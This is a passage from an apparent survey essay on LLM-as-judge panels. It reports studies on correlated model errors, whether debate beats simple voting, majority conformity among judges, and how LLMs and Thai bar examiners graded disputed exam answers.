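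Much of this advantage came from GPT-4's weakness at a simple task. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. Haiku alone reached 0.749 on the same questions, and on another set it outscored the panel by 0.873 to 0.867. Combining the models therefore added little to the best member's accuracy on factual questions, though it helped more with ranking chatbots.

### Nine models and two independent votes

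The case for a panel drawn from several companies is that its members should make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models voted without discussion.

Their task was language inference, which means deciding how two statements are related. For example, a judge might read that a man is playing a guitar on a stage, then decide whether the statement that he is a musician follows from this, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets, in which 100 people had labelled every item. In the third dataset, AlphaNLI, judges instead choose between two hypotheses. A model counted as wrong when its label differed from the one most people had chosen.

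| | MNLI (main set) | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two models' errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of independent judgements, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective number of independent judgements, ten human labels | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

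So on the main set, the nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that equivalent above about 2.6 independent models. Kohli also simulated a panel in which each model kept its own pattern of errors but made them independently of the others. That panel was right about 94 per cent of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real panel.

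All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the main set's items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9 per cent. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong. Agreement was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1 per cent of the items on which the models disagreed.

Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and averaged 0.39 for models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent. Giving more weight to the more accurate models' votes barely helped.

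The comparison with the best single model is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the answer key to identify that model, and people without a key can't do this. The average model was right on about 67.5 per cent of the main set, so using all nine was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than picking one at random.

The figures for human annotators also need to be read with care. Kohli estimated them by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 for each item, so they describe a random crowd better than a committee whose members trained together. (The tenth label makes little difference, since nine with the same correlation would still be worth about 5.5 on the main set.) More importantly, the answer key was based on the majority human label. If most people misread an item, their mistake became the right answer in the key, so it was not counted as a shared human error, while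 nine models that read the item correctly would have counted as all making the same error.

This objection does not explain the whole result. Kohli also tested the models on RewardBench, in which judges choose between two replies and the correct choice is fixed in advance. Their errors there had a correlation of 0.44, so the nine models were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, expanded the panel to 32 models on the same three datasets. By Kohli's method, the panel was still worth only 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes. Li and colleagues then dropped the assumption that each item has one right label and measured how well the panel's votes matched the full spread of human opinion. If people split 60, 30 and 10 per cent between three labels, an ideal panel would split its votes the same way. By this standard, the 32 models did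 as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. A third measure, of how varied the models' departures from human opinion were, gave between 4.2 and 6.5, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because models can be wrong in many different ways and still be far from human opinion on average.

Li and colleagues also found that the most accurate models do not make the best panel. In panels of five or seven, replacing up to two of the top models with less accurate ones that made different mistakes raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Finding the right replacements required human labels, so to choose a panel this way, an organiser without an answer key would have to test the models on other questions and hope that the same pattern held.

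### Debate when agents only count answers

In the usual form of debate between language models, several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. After a few rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) examines how much of the benefit comes from the discussion and how much from the vote.

Their mathematical model treats the beliefs of each agent, meaning each language model in the debate, as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose an agent starts with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer with probability 0.6. It then sees five answers, including its own, from agents with the same beliefs, and adds a ball for each. On average three of the five are right, so the agent has nine balls out of fifteen for the right answer, which is 0.6 again. If all five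 are right, the probability rises to 0.73, and if only one is right, it falls to 0.47, but these gains and losses balance on average.

Choi and colleagues prove that debate does not raise the expected correctness of an agent's beliefs if the agents whose answers it receives are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Under these assumptions, the agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, which means that its expected value after the next step equals its current value. A vote taken before the debate, however, already benefits from combining several separate answers, as the jury theorem predicts.

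The proof assumes that agents give every answer the same weight, however good the argument for it. In the urn, a right answer with a flawless argument adds one ball, and so does a wrong answer with a bad argument. The model therefore leaves out demonstrability, the main reason that human groups improve on algebra problems. Experiments are needed to test whether good arguments influence real language models more than bad ones do.

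Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, using three formats of debate and two, three or five rounds.

| Average accuracy over seven tasks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best version of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The largest losses were in arithmetic, where people would expect discussion to help. A vote among copies of Qwen was right on 99 per cent of the arithmetic problems, but debate in which every copy saw all the others' answers lowered this to between 67 and 76 per cent. A larger version of Qwen, tested on two tasks, lost almost no accuracy through debate but gained none over a vote either.

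Debate did sometimes beat voting. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2 per cent on medical questions and voting scored 82.4. Debate also did better at predicting which of two replies people had preferred, the task most like an LLM judge's work. The best debates scored 50.7 per cent with Qwen and 54.0 with Llama, while voting scored 48.7 and 49.7. But guessing would score about 50 per cent, so these models could hardly do the task with or without discussion.

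In another test, the researchers prevented any agent from changing its answer once it was right. Average accuracy rose to between 82 and 84 per cent, well above that of a vote without debate. So the agents had produced many right answers that, in ordinary debate, they abandoned or the rest of the group failed to adopt. The researchers could protect those answers only because they had the answer key. When they used the majority's answer in place of the key, the accuracy of debate improved to 76.3 per cent at best, just below that of the vote.

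### Where discussion among judges has helped

The best-known positive result comes from ChatEval, a system in which several models with different personas debate the quality of a text. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the system combines the judges' individual verdicts after the debate by a vote or an average, without forcing them to agree. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reports that ChatEval improved the correlation with human ratings by roughly 10 to 16 per cent over a single judge. It also reports that DEBATE, in which one model acts as devil's advocate, did better than earlier single judges at rating summaries and conversations.

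Rating a summary is closer to answering a conceptual question than arithmetic is, so these results are relevant. But both results compare the panel with a single judge. Averaging the ratings of several judges who never talked would also have improved the correlation, so the figures don't show how much the debate added. They also measure agreement with human ratings, and a panel can get better at predicting those without getting better at recognising quality.

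*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) compares discussion with self-reflection. Two models made judgements about culture, exchanged feedback once and answered again. They were more accurate than single models in 19 of 21 settings, by 7.05 per cent on average, but did better than models that reflected on their own answers in only 9. The pair outperformed self-reflection consistently, in 20 of the 21 settings, only when a larger third model settled the outcome. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reconsidering an answer, as it did when Emery Cooper rechecked her ratings of philosophical arguments before discussing them.

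### Unanimity after one round

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) separated the effects of taking a second look, seeing the other judges' verdicts and reading their reasons. Seven models from seven companies judged whether computer programs were correct, and Shu checked their verdicts by running the programs. In each round of debate, every judge saw the other six judges' previous verdicts and up to 400 characters of each one's reasoning, without knowing which model had written it.

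The judges were unanimous on 39.5 per cent of programs before the debate and on 95.2 per cent after one round. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3 per cent moved towards the majority the judge had just seen.

Persuasion by argument explains little of the increase in unanimity. When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without seeing anything from the others, 79.6 per cent of the increase still occurred. Showing them the others' verdicts without reasons produced 91.5 per cent of it. Showing them random verdicts with standard justifications produced 69 per cent, and most of the judges that changed their verdicts moved towards the random majority.

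The debate also removed a useful sign of which verdicts might be wrong. In the first round, when the judges voted separately, the majority was right on 65.3 per cent of the programs that split them four to three, compared with 85.5 per cent of the rest, so a developer could have used close votes to decide which programs to check. At least one judge dissented from about two thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts in that round, but after three rounds of debate every remaining wrong verdict was unanimous.

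These figures describe the easier cases. Shu had to drop any program for which a judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which left 291 of the original 600, and the judges had disagreed much more often about the dropped programs. The result held when Shu removed the model that gave most of the unreadable replies. The judges could not run the code and had only a few sentences to explain a bug. Models with more room to argue might persuade one another more often, though they might equally be persuaded by mistakes. Shu cites a similar finding from *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, that majority pressure keeps agents from correcting errors independently.

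Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people and models as judges on the same material. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of a factual question about a little-known scientific or technological development, and the judges read the exchange and decided which side was right. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

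The accuracy of individual human judges rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. With several people's verdicts combined in a weighted vote, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Among models judging alone, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could have been due to chance. No method of voting or deliberation significantly improved the accuracy of panels of three to seven models.

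In panels of similar models, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs, even though the correct minority had reported more confidence before deliberating. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which is the best evidence in these studies that the choice of judges can make discussion more useful. Kohli's measurements suggest that such diversity is hard to get by choosing models from different companies, and Shu's seven judges followed the majority even though each came from a different company. The questions also had known answers, so it remains untested whether a diverse panel of models would protect a good minority argument about free will.

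### An exam answer that the rules do not cover

Most of these experiments score judges against a single correct label. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which qualified people can defend more than one score. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers separately, without discussion. Each grader had the question, the official grading regulations, a model answer and the candidate's essay.

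Under the regulations, the mark depends on whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 or 6 if it is acceptable and 7 or 8 if it is good. One candidate correctly concluded that a company could demand payment for refrigerators and discussed whether it had acted in good faith, but did not cite section 1023/1, the good-faith exception on which the model answer relied. The regulations do not specify how much such an omission matters.

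The first examiner scored the answer 1, and the other two scored it 7 and 8. All three noticed that it left out the decisive provision. The first thought this made the reasoning unusable, while the others thought the candidate had covered the provision's substance. The study's three main LLM judges, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, scored it 5.5, 6 and 5.5.

Two more answers to the same question had the same omission, and the examiners split over them in the same way. On these three answers, 22 of the 26 models gave average scores in or near the range the two lenient examiners gave. Three models' averages fell between the lenient and strict scores, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, though it gave one of the answers 5.5. Eight of the models had also taken the exam, and those that did well on it were no more likely to mark these answers strictly.

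Over all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for the three main models and 0.36 for the examiners. On the 12 answers where the regulations gave clear guidance, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73, so the models' advantage came almost entirely from agreeing on the three disputed answers, where the regulations gave none. Part of the models' agreement also depended on having the model answer, since their alpha fell to 0.47 when the researchers withheld it.

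Many developers choose an LLM judge by testing which model comes closest to a human panel's average, but that average can hide a minority view. For the three disputed answers, the examiners' averages were 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8, although no examiner gave any of these answers a score between 2 and 6.

| Grader | Scores on the three answers | Average distance from the examiners' average |
|---|---|---|
| Strict examiner | 1, 1, 2 | 3.7 |
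| First lenient examiner | 7, 7, 6 | 1.6 |
| Second lenient examiner | 8, 7, 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5, 7, 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6, 5.5, 6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5, 7, 5.5 | 0.9 |

A model that graded exactly like the strict examiner would come last in this test, and the developer would reject it as inaccurate. Models that score near the middle do best, and models that side with the majority come next. If the developer chose a whole panel with this test, discussion could not bring back a reading that none of the members held.

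Selection can't explain why the models leaned towards the majority, because Akarajaradwong and colleagues chose the three main judges before seeing any scores and included 23 others. The evidence is thin because only one examiner took the strict view, on three answers to one question. That examiner may have been unusually harsh, although the scores on the other two questions show little sign of it.

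The models' consistency has some value, since a candidate's mark should not depend on which examiner reads the essay. A bar council could reasonably decide that the omission deserves a 5 or a 6, but it would then be making a rule. The models' scores in effect set such a rule, though nobody had asked for one. An exam board that relied on the three main models alone would have seen scores of 5.5, 6 and 5.5, and had no reason to suspect a gap in its regulations. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest looking for gaps in the grading rules before choosing a judge, and comparing each model with every defensible human reading instead of the average.
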